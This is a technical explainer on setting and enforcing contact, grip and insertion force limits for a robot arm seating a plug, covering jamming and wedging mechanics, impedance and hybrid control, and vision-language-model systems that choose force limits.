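In transport, the upper limit on contact force with the surroundings is 5 N, the same as in the approach. But the wrist sensor also carries the unit. During an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², the unit's weight contributes 2.9 N and its inertia another 1.5 N, so the sensor reads about 4.4 N even when the unit touches only the fingers. This leaves a margin of about 0.6 N, and a little sensor noise will stop the robot unnecessarily.

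Leaving the payload's weight in the force reading can also hide real contact. Suppose the unit comes down on an obstacle that pushes up with 7 N while the hand is moving steadily. The unit weighs 3 N, so the sensor reads only 4 N and the robot keeps moving.

Subtracting only the weight leaves the 1.5 N from inertia, so the software has to subtract the payload's mass times (g + a), where a is the arm's actual acceleration. It has to do the same for the gripper, which also hangs below the sensor. A 0.8 kg gripper adds 4 N of inertial force at 5 m/s², almost three times as much as the unit does. If the acceleration estimate is poor, a simple remedy is to accelerate more gently, since at 1 m/s² the gripper and the unit together add only about 1.1 N.

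Payload subtraction also helps detect drops. If the robot drops the unit, the software keeps subtracting its 3 N weight, so the corrected reading jumps to 3 N upwards. That jump, together with fingers that close further than the width of the plug, is good evidence of a drop.

### Placement: land, confirm, release

With the payload subtracted, the wrist reading starts at zero and rises as the arm lowers the unit and the tray takes the load. At 3 N, the tray carries the unit's full weight. Any force above 3 N comes from the arm pressing down, so an upper limit of 8 N allows 5 N of pressing. The touchdown speed follows from the impact formula. At 20 mm per second, an arm with an effective mass of 2.3 kg, including the unit, produces a peak impact force of about 3 N.

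After touchdown, the commanded position keeps moving down below the tray surface at 20 mm per second. If the impedance controller has a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre, the force rises by 20 N per second. It reaches 3 N after 0.15 seconds and 8 N after 0.4 seconds, so the robot has 0.25 seconds, or five time steps, to detect that the unit has landed and stop.

Maldonado, Bozcuoğlu and Zetzsche (2020), in *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features for Reliable Object Placing*, tried to detect when an object touched down without using a force threshold. Their household robot put a glass on a table 60 times while recording signals from its wrist sensor and a microphone in its head. To make the sound less reliable, an experimenter knocked on the robot's hand in 20 runs and on the table in another 20. A classifier used the loudness of the sound and the frequency content of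 the force and torque signals to identify whether the glass was making contact.

Loudness was the most informative input. Force and torque looked much the same when the glass touched down and when the arm lifted it again, but the sound differed. The knocks caused little trouble because the classifier could check them against the force.

The headline accuracy of 99.94% is not very informative, because contact is so rare in the data that a detector that always output "no contact" would score 99.82% on the test set. More usefully, the classifier found 97% of the contact samples, and 95% of the samples it labelled as contact were correct. Maldonado and colleagues seem to have divided individual samples between training and testing, so neighbouring moments from one landing could be in both sets. They also used only one glass and one table, and a plastic housing on a tray would make less noise.

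The robot can detect from sound when the unit touches the tray, but not how much of the weight the tray is carrying, so the release gate still needs the 3 N force reading. It should also check the torque, because a unit that lands with one edge on the tray's rim can produce the same 3 N. If that support is 20 mm off centre, it produces a torque of 0.06 newton-metres at the wrist, which the robot can detect only if its sensor can resolve a torque that small.

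Sensor noise can make a low release threshold unusable. In a peg-in-hole test, Tan and colleagues had the hand let go after a spike in force followed by a drop. They compared a finger sensor, whose noise had a standard deviation of about 0.12 N, with a wrist sensor at 1.1 N. A threshold of three standard deviations often made the hand let go too early, so they used ten, which is 1.2 N for the finger and 11 N for the wrist. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts with the finger sensor and 2 of 20 with the wrist sensor. An 11 N threshold would not work for the plug task, because the arm would exceed the 8 N limit before it confirmed the landing. A force sensor in the fingers avoids the problem, and averaging several wrist readings while the unit sits still would reduce it.

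The arm should stop pressing before the fingers open. If it is still pressing with 5 N beyond the unit's weight, the controller's spring will push the hand down 5 mm as soon as the grip loosens, and the fingertips may hit the rim of the housing.

During the retreat, a harmful force may be too small to measure. If a finger catches the unit 40 mm above the tray and the unit is 40 mm wide, a sideways push of 1.5 N is enough to tip it over. No force limit will reliably prevent this with a noisy wrist sensor, so the engineer has to control the motion instead, by opening the fingers wide and moving the hand straight up.

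### The bands for the plug task

The numbers below are illustrative. Grip force is per finger, and contact force is the reading after subtracting the payload. Contact is still forbidden during approach, carry and transport, so the 5 N limit in those phases is a threshold for stopping the robot. Grasp and lift need extra grip force because the holder and the fixture may resist the pull.

| Phase | Contact force (N) | Grip force (N) | Limit on motion |
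|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Stop at 5 | 0 | 35 mm/s within 20 mm of the housing |
| Grasp | At most 3, on the holder | At most 30; at least 6 before the pull | Fingers close at 20 mm/s or less |
| Carry | Stop at 5 | 4 to 30 | As for approach |
| Lift | At most 5, on the fixture | 12 to 30 | Straight up |
| Transport | Stop at 5 | 7 to 30 | Acceleration at most 5 m/s²; slow near obstacles |
| Placement | At most 8, on the tray | 7 to 30 | 20 mm/s at touchdown |
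| Release | 3 to 8, on the tray | Falls to 0 | Arm still |
| Retreat | Below what the wrist sensor can measure | 0 | Straight up, fingers wide open |

If people work within reach of the arm, a separate set of limits caps the values in every row. The current standard for industrial robot cells is ISO 10218-2:2025, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). It doesn't cover consumer robots. According to the contents list in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the contact limits are in Annex M, which is informative, meaning it gives guidance. Zanella and colleagues report that the annex keeps the limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, unchanged.

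For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives those limits as 280 N in the first half-second of contact and 140 N after that. It calculates that the UR10e, a common industrial arm, can move at up to 0.26 m per second within the 280 N limit. For a hand that the robot traps against something, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives 0.13 m per second for a UR arm. The plug task's own limits are much stricter near the housing, but in open space the limit for people may be what slows the arm.

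The force limits for people also depend on the contact area. According to Zanella and colleagues, the listed forces assume an area of no more than about one square centimetre, and the permitted force decreases in proportion when the area is smaller. A corner of the plug with a tenth of that area would therefore reduce the 140 N limit to about 14 N, less than the 20 N push needed for insertion.

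## Setting the limits for insertion

Insertion takes more force than any other part of the plug task and needs the most detailed limits. A push that jams the plug can be as strong as one that seats it and differ only in direction. The phase table still lacks numbers for search, insert, seat and recovery, and all the figures below for these phases are illustrative.

### Forces that do the work and forces that signal trouble

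During search, the tip of the plug slides across the top of the housing. The downward force only has to keep the two in contact, so 1 N is enough. The rim cracks at 10 N, and the same safety factor as in the approach gives an upper limit of 5 N. If the coefficient of friction between plug and housing is 0.3, a 5 N push produces 1.5 N of sideways friction. A much larger sideways force means the tip has caught on something, so the sideways limit is 3 N.

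Torque is especially useful for detecting misalignment in this phase. When the tip hangs partly over the opening, the housing pushes back off centre and twists the plug. *Imitation and Supervised Learning of Compliance for Robotic Assembly* (2021) reports the forces on a peg during insertion attempts with different misalignments. The vertical force settled at the same value each time, while the torques changed with the misalignment, though not in proportion to it. A robot that monitors only vertical force therefore can't tell how far off centre the plug is.

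During insertion, the plug slides between the walls and should meet little resistance. A limit of 8 N allows for friction but is below the 10 N that cracks the rim. This protects the rim if the transition gate opened too early and the tip is still resting on it. The sideways limit stays at 3 N.

Seating is different because only force along the axis pushes the plug into place. The plug needs 20 N, and a limit of 25 N allows for variation between parts. If the weakest base in a press test fails at 50 N, this limit is half the force that does damage, as it is for the rim. Sideways force does not help seat the plug and loads the thin walls, so its limit is 5 N.

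In some tasks the axial limit should be the tighter one. A peg that fits loosely needs little axial force, so a strong axial force probably means the peg is pressing on the surface beside the hole. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) penalizes excessive force between the peg and the insertion surface when training a simulated robot to insert pegs into a board. It also checks the insertion force of each successful attempt before keeping it as a demonstration for other policies.

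*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* limits only the axial force. The sideways force has no limit of its own, even though the paper says that slanted insertion produces large sideways forces and torques that make jamming more likely.

### Mating forces of real connectors

An engineer with a real plug would start from its data sheet. Data sheets often give a nominal insertion force, and the limit should be higher than that, according to *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training assembly policies in simulation.

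Measurements from robots are a useful check. In the *Contact Harness* tests, a robot plugged in 15 types of connector ten times each. The median peak force ranged from 15.0 N for Ethernet to 24.0 N for VGA, with an average of 20.0 N across the types.

These numbers partly reflect the robot's settings. Its soft limit during alignment and the final push was 20 N, or 25 N for larger plugs, so a median close to those values may show only that the robot pushed up to its limit. The peak could also have come from a bump during the search. The lower medians are more informative. Nine of the ten Ethernet attempts succeeded, so at least some of those plugs went in with a peak of about 15 N or less. The set-up also matters, since the USB-A median was 18.4 N on the test bench and 24.5 N on a real PC. The plug task's 20 N is plausible for a connector, but these measurements can't replace a test of the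 actual part.

### Wedging near the mouth of the opening

In 1982, the engineer Daniel Whitney analysed two ways a peg can get stuck during insertion, jamming and wedging. *On the correctness of using two-dimensional representations* (Lan, Castellani and colleagues, 2023) restates the definitions. In jamming, the peg stops because the forces and torques on it are misdirected. In wedging, a tilted peg is braced between two points of the hole and stays stuck even after the robot stops pushing.

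Wedging depends on friction and depth. A tilted peg touches the hole at its tip on one side and at the mouth on the other. At each point the wall can push back at any angle up to arctan μ from the perpendicular, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the peg is shallow enough, the two wall forces can point straight at each other and squeeze the peg between them. This requires

l ≤ μd, or equivalently θ ≥ c/μ

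Here l is the insertion depth, d is the peg's diameter, θ is its tilt in radians and c is the clearance divided by the diameter of the hole.

If the plug is 8 mm wide, the opening is 8.1 mm wide and μ is 0.3, the plug can wedge only in the first 2.4 mm, and only if it tilts by at least 2.4 degrees. Whitney (2004) describes wedging in the lecture slides *Rigid Part Mating* as friction that blocks insertion regardless of the insertion force. Pushing harder on a wedged plug can only squeeze the walls harder, which is another reason to keep the limit low until the plug is well inside.

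Jamming and wedging also need different remedies. According to the thesis *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, changing the direction of the force easily clears a jam, while wedging is more complex and involves deformation of the parts. A robot can test which has occurred by stopping its push and gently moving the plug. If the plug moves freely, it was probably jammed, and if it stays stuck, it is probably wedged.

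### Jamming and the ratio of forces

Jamming can happen at any depth. To see when, consider a peg of radius r that touches the hole at the same two points and is just about to slide. The robot applies a downward force Fz, a sideways force Fx and a torque M, all measured at the tip. The wall pushes back with f₁ at the mouth and f₂ at the tip, and friction adds μ times each of these upwards. For slow movement the forces and torques must balance:

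Fz = μ(f₁ + f₂)

Fx = f₂ − f₁

M = l·f₁ + μr(f₁ − f₂)

Eliminating f₁ and f₂ leaves a relation between two ratios. A peg that tilts the other way gives the same relation with the opposite sign, so the peg keeps sliding only if

|M/(rFz) + μ(1 + λ)·Fx/Fz| < λ, where λ = l/(2μr)

When a peg touches only one wall, the forces must also satisfy |Fx/Fz| < 1/μ, because the push Fz has to exceed the friction at that wall, μFx. In *Study on Three Dimensional Dual Peg-in-hole in Robot Automatic Assembly*, Fei, Wan and Zhao derive the same bound for a part with two pegs.

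These conditions enclose a parallelogram-shaped safe region on Whitney's diagram of the two ratios. The region grows with depth because λ does, so the push can be less accurate the deeper the plug goes.

These conditions involve only ratios, so if the arm pushes at a slant, pushing twice as hard also doubles the sideways force and the plug stays jammed. *Adaptive Manipulation Potential and Haptic Estimation for Tool-Mediated Interaction* (2026) includes a simulation of a tool entering a screw head slightly off centre. The tool slid in with a low, steady force when there was no friction, but it jammed when the friction coefficient was 1, and the contact force kept growing after the tool had stopped moving deeper.

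The torque depends on where the sideways force acts. Suppose the fingers hold the plug at a height h above the tip and push it sideways without twisting it. The torque about the tip is then −hFx, and the first condition becomes

|Fx/Fz| < l / (2μ·|h − l/2 − μr|)

The fingers in the plug task grip 30 mm above the tip, which gives these values:

| Depth | Largest ratio of sideways force to push | Sideways force that jams a 5 N push | Sideways force that jams a 20 N push |
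|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.12 | 0.6 N | 2.4 N |
| 4 mm | 0.25 | 1.2 N | 5.0 N |
| 6 mm | 0.39 | 1.9 N | 7.8 N |
| 10 mm | 0.70 | 3.5 N | 14.0 N |

The limit in the first row is hard to enforce. With a light push at a depth of 2 mm, 0.6 N of sideways force is enough to jam the plug, but the wrist sensor in Tan and colleagues' peg test had about 1.1 N of noise. During insert, the robot should therefore detect a jam from lack of progress, which already triggers recovery after half a second. During seat, the push is strong enough for the robot to measure the ratio. A limit of 0.3 leaves some margin below the 0.39 at which the plug jams when seating begins, and the robot can apply it once the push exceeds 10 N.

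Measuring the torque at the tip is harder. Software has to subtract the contribution of the sideways force, which acts 0.15 m away, from the torque at the wrist. A 1.1 N error in that force produces a 0.165 N·m error in the torque at the tip. At a depth of 6 mm and a push of 20 N, a torque of 0.2 N·m is enough to jam the plug. Averaging ten readings would cut random noise to about a third, which makes a torque limit workable if the arm moves slowly.

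A better remedy is to reduce the sideways force and torque at the source. If the sideways force acted only 10 mm above the tip, the largest permitted ratio at 6 mm would rise from 0.39 to 1.7. Whitney's slides describe a passive device, the Remote Center Compliance, that applies this idea by letting the held part shift and tilt around a point close to the tip. In the experimental data on the slides, the peg needed hardly any insertion force beyond what it took to cross the sloped edge of the hole. An impedance controller can imitate the device in software by setting its springs to act around the tip instead of the wrist.

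The formulas model a round peg in two dimensions. Lan and colleagues show that this model gets the contact points right but not the forces, because in three dimensions the forces need not lie in one plane. As a result, it can wrongly predict a jam or miss a real one. For wedging, the formula errs on the safe side, since the real danger zone is no deeper than it gives. Lan and colleagues don't say how large the errors typically are.

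Connectors with several pins are more complicated still. For two parallel pegs, Fei and colleagues count 20 kinds of point contact and 33 possible jamming diagrams. The ratio limit for a real plug should therefore come from trial insertions, with the formula as a starting point. The trials need their own low force limits, because jamming and wedging can damage both the parts and the robot (Goli, 2024, *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg hole disassembly*).

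### Total force cannot identify a jam

Suppose a good insertion has a push of 20 N and a sideways force of 2 N at a depth of 6 mm. The total force is √(20² + 2²), or 20.1 N. In a second attempt at the same depth, the push is 12 N and the sideways force is 8 N. The ratio of sideways force to push is 0.67, above 0.39, so the plug is jammed, even though the total force is 14.4 N, lower than in the good insertion.

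A limit of 25 N on total force allows both attempts, while a limit of 15 N stops the good insertion and allows the jam. No limit on total force can stop the jam without also stopping the good insertion, because the jam has the smaller total. Separate limits of 25 N along the axis and 5 N sideways allow the good insertion and stop the jam.

Direction limits alone miss some jams. With a push of 11 N and a sideways force of 4.5 N, both forces are within their limits, but the plug sticks at 6 mm. The ratio limit of 0.3 detects this jam because the ratio of sideways force to push is 0.41.

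### Snap-fit parts

Many connectors and buckles have a latch that bends as the part goes in and springs back after passing an edge. The force rises while the latch bends, falls when it springs back, and rises again when the part reaches the bottom. A single upper limit covers only part of this pattern. If the force never rises, the latch may be broken or missing, and if it rises without falling, the part hasn't engaged.

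For a latching version of the plug, the engineer could require a peak between 15 and 25 N, then a drop of at least 5 N within half a millimetre, at roughly the depth where the latch should engage. The expected peak needs some tolerance because, as Noseworthy and colleagues point out, the force needed for a snap-fit part depends on its material and can change with extended use.

A drop in force doesn't prove that a latch has engaged, so the robot also has to check the depth. Whitney's slides show that the insertion force on a rigid peg also rises and then falls while the peg touches the hole at two points. The force falls partly because the contact points move apart as the peg goes deeper, so smaller wall forces can resist a given torque.

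Depth also distinguishes a fully inserted plug from one that has caught partway, which force alone can't do. The HDMI socket in the *Contact Harness* tests has a second metal edge hidden deep inside, and a plug can catch on it halfway in. The force then rises to the limit and the plug stops, as it does when fully inserted.

The drop in resistance when the latch gives way can cause an impact. If an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre pushes with 20 N, its commanded position is 20 mm ahead of the hand. Suppose the latch gives way 1 mm before the bottom and the resistance falls to 5 N. The unbalanced force accelerates a 2 kg arm to about 0.12 m per second over that last millimetre. If the bottom has a stiffness of 10,000 N per metre and nothing damps the motion, the total force peaks at about 40 N, well above the 25 N limit. Strong damping along the axis reduces the peak. Otherwise the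 engineer needs a separate, very brief limit for this impact, supported by a drop test on the base.

### Grip force during insertion

The fingers push the plug through friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must squeeze as hard as the arm pushes, so a 20 N push needs 20 N on each finger. Transport needs about 4.4 N before any safety margin, even with the heavier finished unit. If the arm is allowed to push with 25 N, the lower grip limit must also be 25 N. The upper limit is 30 N, and the plug dents at 40 N, so the grip band for seating is only 5 N wide, from 25 N to 30 N.

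The band disappears if the fingers are oily. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, the 20 N push needs 33 N per finger, which is more than the upper limit. The engineer then has to clean or replace the fingertips, or give them a small ledge that pushes on the back of the plug. The robot in the *Contact Harness* tests did something similar for its final push, letting go of the connector, taking hold again behind the head and pushing from there.

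Slip is a common cause of failed insertions. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 N and set the force threshold high enough to allow this from the start. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and they attribute the failures to an unstable grasp that let the part slip. They conclude that the best threshold may change during the task, low until the buckle is aligned and high only after that. The threshold may not be the only cause of the failures, because they also varied the starting positions more than in an earlier test in which every buckle went in.

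Small plugs can also rotate between the fingertips, because a small contact area gives little resistance to twisting. This happened with small connectors in the *Contact Harness* tests, where the robot couldn't grip harder without damaging the touch sensors on its fingers.

Slip also makes the depth measurement wrong. If the plug slides 2 mm up between the fingers, the hand reaches the 10 mm position while the plug is only 8 mm deep. The gate into the lift phase then opens even though the plug isn't seated. A camera view of the plug or a touch sensor in the fingers can detect the slip.

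The robot should tighten its grip before the plug enters the opening, because fingers that close unevenly could press the plug against a wall of the opening. The carry phase is a good time to do this, since its grip band also goes up to 30 N. The fingers have to tighten slowly to limit overshoot. At 5 mm per second, with the 66-millisecond delay that Tan and colleagues measured and a stiffness of 10,000 N per metre, the force overshoots by about 3.3 N, so a target of 26 N peaks at about 29.3 N, just below the upper limit.

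### The completed phase table

Recovering a stuck plug requires a limit on pulling force. Suppose the housing's weight and the friction of the fixture together hold the housing down with 5 N. A stronger pull on the plug would lift the housing out, so the limit is 4 N. If pulling within that limit and making a few gentle sideways movements don't free the plug, the robot should stop and call for help.

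The speed and acceleration limits from the earlier table still apply, and the 35 mm per second limit also covers the first touch during search. "Push" and "pull" are forces along the plug's axis, and grip force is per finger.

| Phase | Contact force (N) | Grip force (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Stop at 5 | 0 |
| Grasp | At most 3, on the holder | At most 30; at least 6 before the pull |
| Carry | Stop at 5 | 4 to 30, reaching 25 before search |
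| Search | Push 1 to 5; sideways at most 3 | 25 to 30 |
| Insert | Push at most 8; sideways at most 3 | 25 to 30 |
| Seat | Push at most 25, with a peak of at least 15; sideways at most 5, and at most 0.3 times the push once the push exceeds 10 | 25 to 30 |
| Lift | At most 5, on the fixture | 12 to 30 |
| Transport | Stop at 5 | 7 to 30 |
| Placement | At most 8, on the tray | 7 to 30 |
| Release | 3 to 8, on the tray | Falls to 0 |
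| Retreat | Below what the wrist sensor can measure | 0 |
| Recovery | Pull at most 4; sideways at most 3 | 8 to 30 |

The 15 N minimum in the seat row applies to the peak force during the phase, not to every moment. A plug that reaches full depth without meeting that much resistance has probably bent or missed the electrical contacts.

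## Holding the robot to the limits while it moves

The controller has to keep the arm within the limits in the completed phase table. A policy that sends 20 commands per second can't do this alone, because the force of a collision can peak between two commands. A controller that runs hundreds of times per second reacts much sooner, and it can follow fixed rules that hold no matter what the policy has learned.

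### Stopping at a threshold

The simplest such rule is the guarded move, in which the robot moves towards a surface and stops when a switch trips or a force reading passes a threshold. Lozano-Perez (1982), in *Robot Programming*, credits the idea to a 1975 paper by Will and Grossman. In his example, a robot assembling a pump lowers the cover until the wrist sensor registers a chosen upward force, then lets go.

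The force can still exceed the threshold because the arm takes a moment to stop. Suppose a rigid, position-controlled arm lowers the plug onto the housing at 20 mm per second and stops 50 milliseconds after the force reaches the threshold. It travels another 1 mm, which adds 10 N if the housing has a stiffness of 10,000 N per metre. That cracks the rim however low the threshold is. An arm under impedance control with a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre adds only about 0.9 N, because most of the extra millimetre stretches the arm's spring.

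Commercial arms often have built-in collision detection. Franka Robotics' *libfranka 0.15.0*, the reference for programming a seven-joint arm common in research, describes two force thresholds for each joint and for each direction at the hand. If a force falls between the lower and upper thresholds, the arm reports contact to the program. If it exceeds the upper threshold, the arm treats it as a collision and stops. The program can set one pair of thresholds for speeding up and braking and another for steady motion, probably because inertia distorts the force estimate during acceleration.

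Steady motion could be an approach or an insertion, so the program still has to change the thresholds for each phase. Changing them during a movement is awkward. The arm's control loop runs 1,000 times per second, and ROS's *Class Robot*, which documents the same library, advises against changing thresholds from inside the loop because the command travels over the network. The same advice applies to setting the payload, which changes twice in the plug task. The robot can update the payload while it pauses after a grasp, but the change from insert to seat happens while it is pushing.

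The default thresholds would suit the plug task badly. The source code of ROS's driver for the Franka arm sets both the lower and upper force thresholds for steady motion to 20 N. With those values, the arm wouldn't report the 10 N knock that cracks the housing, but it could stop during the 20 N push that seats the plug. It is more sensible to set the built-in threshold to about 30 N as a last resort and enforce the phase limits in a separate fast loop.

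Mecademic, which makes small industrial arms, offers several ways to apply its torque limits. One setting suspends them while the joints speed up or brake. This avoids false alarms, but it also leaves the limits off as the arm brakes near the housing, when a finger is likely to hit the housing. The newer default compares each motor's torque with the torque calculated for the movement, which allows much smaller thresholds. Still, Mecademic describes the limits only as a way to improve the chances of protecting the robot and its surroundings in a collision.

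### Choosing between force and position

Some phases need a steady pushing force, which a guard can't maintain because it can only stop the push. During search, for example, the plug has to press on the housing with 1 to 5 N while it slides. Hybrid position and force control does this by controlling force in some directions and position in the others.

The idea builds on a formal model of contact from Mason's *Compliance and Force Control for Computer-Controlled Manipulators* (1981). Raibert and Craig summarise the model in *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators*. It divides a manipulation task into components, much like the phases in the phase table, each with its own set of contacting surfaces. The surfaces impose natural constraints. For example, a hand can't move through a rigid surface, or exert a force along it if it is frictionless. The programmer then adds artificial constraints,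 such as a chosen force into the surface and a chosen speed along it.

Raibert and Craig turned this model into a controller. A list of zeros and ones assigns each direction to position control (0) or force control (1). A position loop corrects position errors with whatever force that takes, while a force loop corrects force errors regardless of where the hand ends up.

The choice of which directions to put under force control and which under position control changes with the phase. During search, the plug needs force control along its axis and position control sideways. During insertion, the controller should instead control the descent along the axis and keep the sideways force near zero, so that the plug yields to the walls. If it kept holding the sideways position, a 1 mm misalignment against walls with a stiffness of 10,000 N per metre would produce 10 N, more than three times the limit.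 Seating needs force control along the axis again.

Featherstone (1999) points out that this contact model can't describe every contact, because six numbers for the position and orientation of its coordinate frame aren't enough. This limitation could matter when a tilted plug touches the opening at two points.

Force control is dangerous when the robot has nothing to push against. If the plug misses the housing, the arm never meets a 3 N force target and the controller keeps driving it down. An arm with an effective mass of 2 kg would accelerate at 1.5 m/s² and reach about 0.39 m/s after 50 mm. According to the impact formula, it would then hit whatever lay below with about 55 N.

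Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, trained policies to choose between force and position control in each direction at every time step. The simulated task was to insert a peg that breaks at 10 N. The policies initially almost never chose force control, because early in training the arm is mostly in free space, where force control performs poorly. Brown and colleagues therefore added a training term that compares each choice with whether the simulator recorded contact.

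| Policy | Success | Pegs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Position control only | 95.4% | 1.6% |
| Learned choice, without the contact term | 82.0% | 8.2% |
| Learned choice, with the contact term | 97.0% | 0 |

The advantage was larger on a real arm when the estimated hole position was off by up to 7.5 mm. The learned choice then succeeded in 68% of attempts and position control in 33%.

In simulation, the policies trained with the contact term used force control in 84% of the time steps with contact and 2.9% of those without. They had largely learned to recognise contact, but 2.9% is too high for a guarantee, so a robot whose policy chooses the control mode still needs a fixed speed limit.

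### Limiting the stretch of the spring

Impedance control, which Neville Hogan described in 1985, sets a relation between force and position, so the controller doesn't have to choose between them:

F = K(x_ref − x) − Dv

F is the force the controller applies at the hand, x_ref is the commanded position (the reference), x is the actual position and v is the hand's velocity. K is the stiffness and D is the damping, and both can differ by direction. At rest only the spring term remains, so in the plug task a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre and a reference 20 mm ahead of the hand produce the 20 N push.

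Lowering the stiffness to 400 N per metre reduces the force from 20 N to 8 N, but only while the reference stays where it is. If the policy keeps moving the reference forward, the force reaches 20 N again once the reference is 50 mm ahead of the robot's actual position. Low stiffness makes the force build up more slowly but doesn't set a maximum, an objection that Stranghöner and colleagues raise to methods in which a policy learns its own stiffness.

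To set a maximum force, the controller also has to limit how far the reference can get ahead of the hand. If that distance never exceeds the force limit divided by K, the spring can't push harder than the limit. With K at 1,000 N per metre, the 8 N limit for insertion allows 8 mm and the 25 N limit for seating allows 25 mm. The allowed distance can differ by direction, so during seating the controller could allow 25 mm along the axis and 5 mm sideways.

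This rule needs only joint positions and a controller that accurately produces the stiffness it is set to, and it works whatever the policy outputs. It doesn't limit the force of an impact, so the speed limit near the housing still applies. It also slows the arm in free space, because the same spring moves the arm there. With a 5 N limit, the arm can accelerate 2 kg at no more than 2.5 m/s².

### A limit that shrinks on contact

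SHaRe-RL, Stranghöner and colleagues' system for training insertion on a real robot, avoids this problem by making the limit depend on the measured contact force F:

F_lim = α(F) · F_max, with α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) · e^(−F/θ)

F_max is the largest force the controller may command. Without contact, α is 1 and the controller can use all of F_max. As the contact force rises, α falls towards a minimum, α_min, at a rate set by θ. On the real robot, the limit is 30 N in free space and settles at 5 N in contact.

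To see how it settles, suppose the policy always pushes as hard as it may. Suppose also that the contact is rigid, so that the force measured at each step equals the force commanded at the step before. Each force then determines the next one:

F_next = α(F) · F_max

The force can stay constant only at a value F\* for which F\* = α(F\*) · F_max. With F_max = 30 N, a constant force of 5 N requires α(5 N) = 5/30. Once the engineer has chosen the floor, this condition determines θ.

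Whether the force actually reaches F\* depends on how steeply the limit falls. If the force is slightly too high, the next limit is too low, and the error at each step is |α′(F\*)| · F_max times the previous one. The error shrinks only if this factor is below 1. Writing r for F\*/F_max and substituting the exponential gives the condition

(1 − α_min/r) · ln[(1 − α_min)/(r − α_min)] < 1

With a floor of 0.10, the left side is 1.04 and the condition fails. The force ends up alternating between about 3.9 and 6.6 N. With a floor of 0.12, the left side is 0.82. Starting from 30 N, the force then goes to 3.6, 6.8, 4.1 and 6.0 N and converges to 5 N. The condition holds only for floors above about 0.104. With no floor, the left side is ln(F_max/F\*), so the limit is stable only if F_max is less than about 2.7 times F\*.

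Real contact is not perfectly rigid, and filters delay the force signal, so Stranghöner and colleagues also tested the limit on the robot. They commanded 20 N against a rigid stop 20 times. The force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target after 303 milliseconds on average, and then varied with a standard deviation of 0.37 N. The first peak of an impact in the plug task comes after about 22 milliseconds, so the limit would act too late to soften the impact, but it would reduce the steady push that follows.

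The robot can stay within both the 30 N free-space limit and the 5 N limit at which it stops in the approach row of the phase table, because they apply to different forces. The 30 N limit applies to the force the controller commands, which in free space goes into moving the arm. The 5 N limit applies to the measured contact force, which is zero until the hand touches something.

The extra force in free space makes the robot faster. When operators recorded demonstrations with the adaptive limit, every attempt succeeded, and the average time was 4.5 seconds. With a fixed limit on the reference distance, 90% succeeded, with an average time of 5.2 seconds, and the rest ran out of time.

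The adaptive limit responds to the amount of force, whatever its purpose, so a 5 N setting would also stop the plug from seating. F\* therefore has to change with the phase, for example from 5 N in search to 25 N in seating. The stability condition still holds at 25 N, where its left side is 0.18 even without a floor.

### A slow model sets the limit and a fast loop enforces it

In *Contact Harness*, a vision-language model chooses the next movement and a soft force limit for the current stage. The real-robot tests used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which takes seconds to make each decision, but contact can change within tens of milliseconds. A separate loop therefore enforces the limit every 50 milliseconds on one robot and every 20 milliseconds on the other.

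The loop divides each movement into small steps and reads the force before each one. If the force along an axis is above the soft limit and the step would increase that force, the loop discards that part of the step and doesn't add it to later steps. Movement along the surface or away from it continues, so the robot can slide a plug across a housing while pressing on it. If the total force reaches 50 N, the loop aborts the movement and cancels any queued commands.

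The loop checks the force before each step, so the step itself can take the force past the limit. At the robot's top speed of 35 mm per second, a 50-millisecond step covers 1.75 mm, which adds 1.75 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre. In the plug task, the force could therefore pass the 8 N insertion limit and reach 9.75 N, just below the 10 N that cracks the rim. The loop also checks each of the three axes separately, so a diagonal force can reach 1.7 times the soft limit. For the plug task, the axes should line up with the plug, and the sideways force should have a separate limit from the push.

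The robot fully inserted the connector in 136 of 150 trials. It succeeded every time with the five easiest connector types and 78% of the time with the five hardest. The main causes of failure were slipping plugs, blurry or blocked camera views and interruptions to the model service. Successful insertions took more than six minutes on average, and the model's decisions and observations accounted for about 90% of that time.

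A simulated test compared low-level control with and without compliance and the soft limit. In one task, the robot had to insert a peg that needed a sustained push of more than 15 N to go all the way in. With both, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. With stiff position control and no limit, it failed all ten, and the average peak force over four contact tasks rose from 9.7 to 28.6 N. Because the researchers removed the compliance and the limit together, the result doesn't show how much each one helps.

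Another version kept the fast loop, but the model didn't receive the force readings. The average peak force was 8.5 N, so the loop kept forces low even without the model using those readings. But the model still has to raise the limit at the right time, because the loop enforces whatever limit the model has set.

### Adjusting the stiffness by phase

Zhang and colleagues' CompliantVLA-adaptor changes the robot's stiffness instead of the force limit. About once per second, a vision-language model uses camera images and force readings to classify the current phase as free motion, approach, contact or retreat. Its instructions are to set the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact, with less stiffness along the direction of movement than across it. A controller running at 1,000 Hz multiplies the chosen stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, and lowers that factor when the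 force exceeds a safe threshold.

Zhang and colleagues added the adaptor to three existing VLAs on their eight simulated tasks. A run failed if the force stayed above 30 N for three readings in a row. The average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, so more than four in five attempts still failed. On a real arm, the stiffness ranged from 400 to 600 (presumably in N per metre) for wiping a whiteboard and from 800 to 1,000 for pushing a 3 kg box. The forces stayed within the safe limit in both tasks.

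Low stiffness in contact suits wiping better than seating a plug. With a stiffness of 400 N per metre scaled by a factor of 0.2, a 20 N push would need the reference 250 mm beyond the plug. The factor also can't guarantee a maximum force, because it reduces the spring's push to no less than a fifth, and the policy can keep moving the reference forward.

The adaptor failed all ten attempts at *Contact Harness*'s own simulated insertion task. Stiffness may not be the main reason, since none of the other trained policies tested on that task succeeded more than twice in ten attempts.

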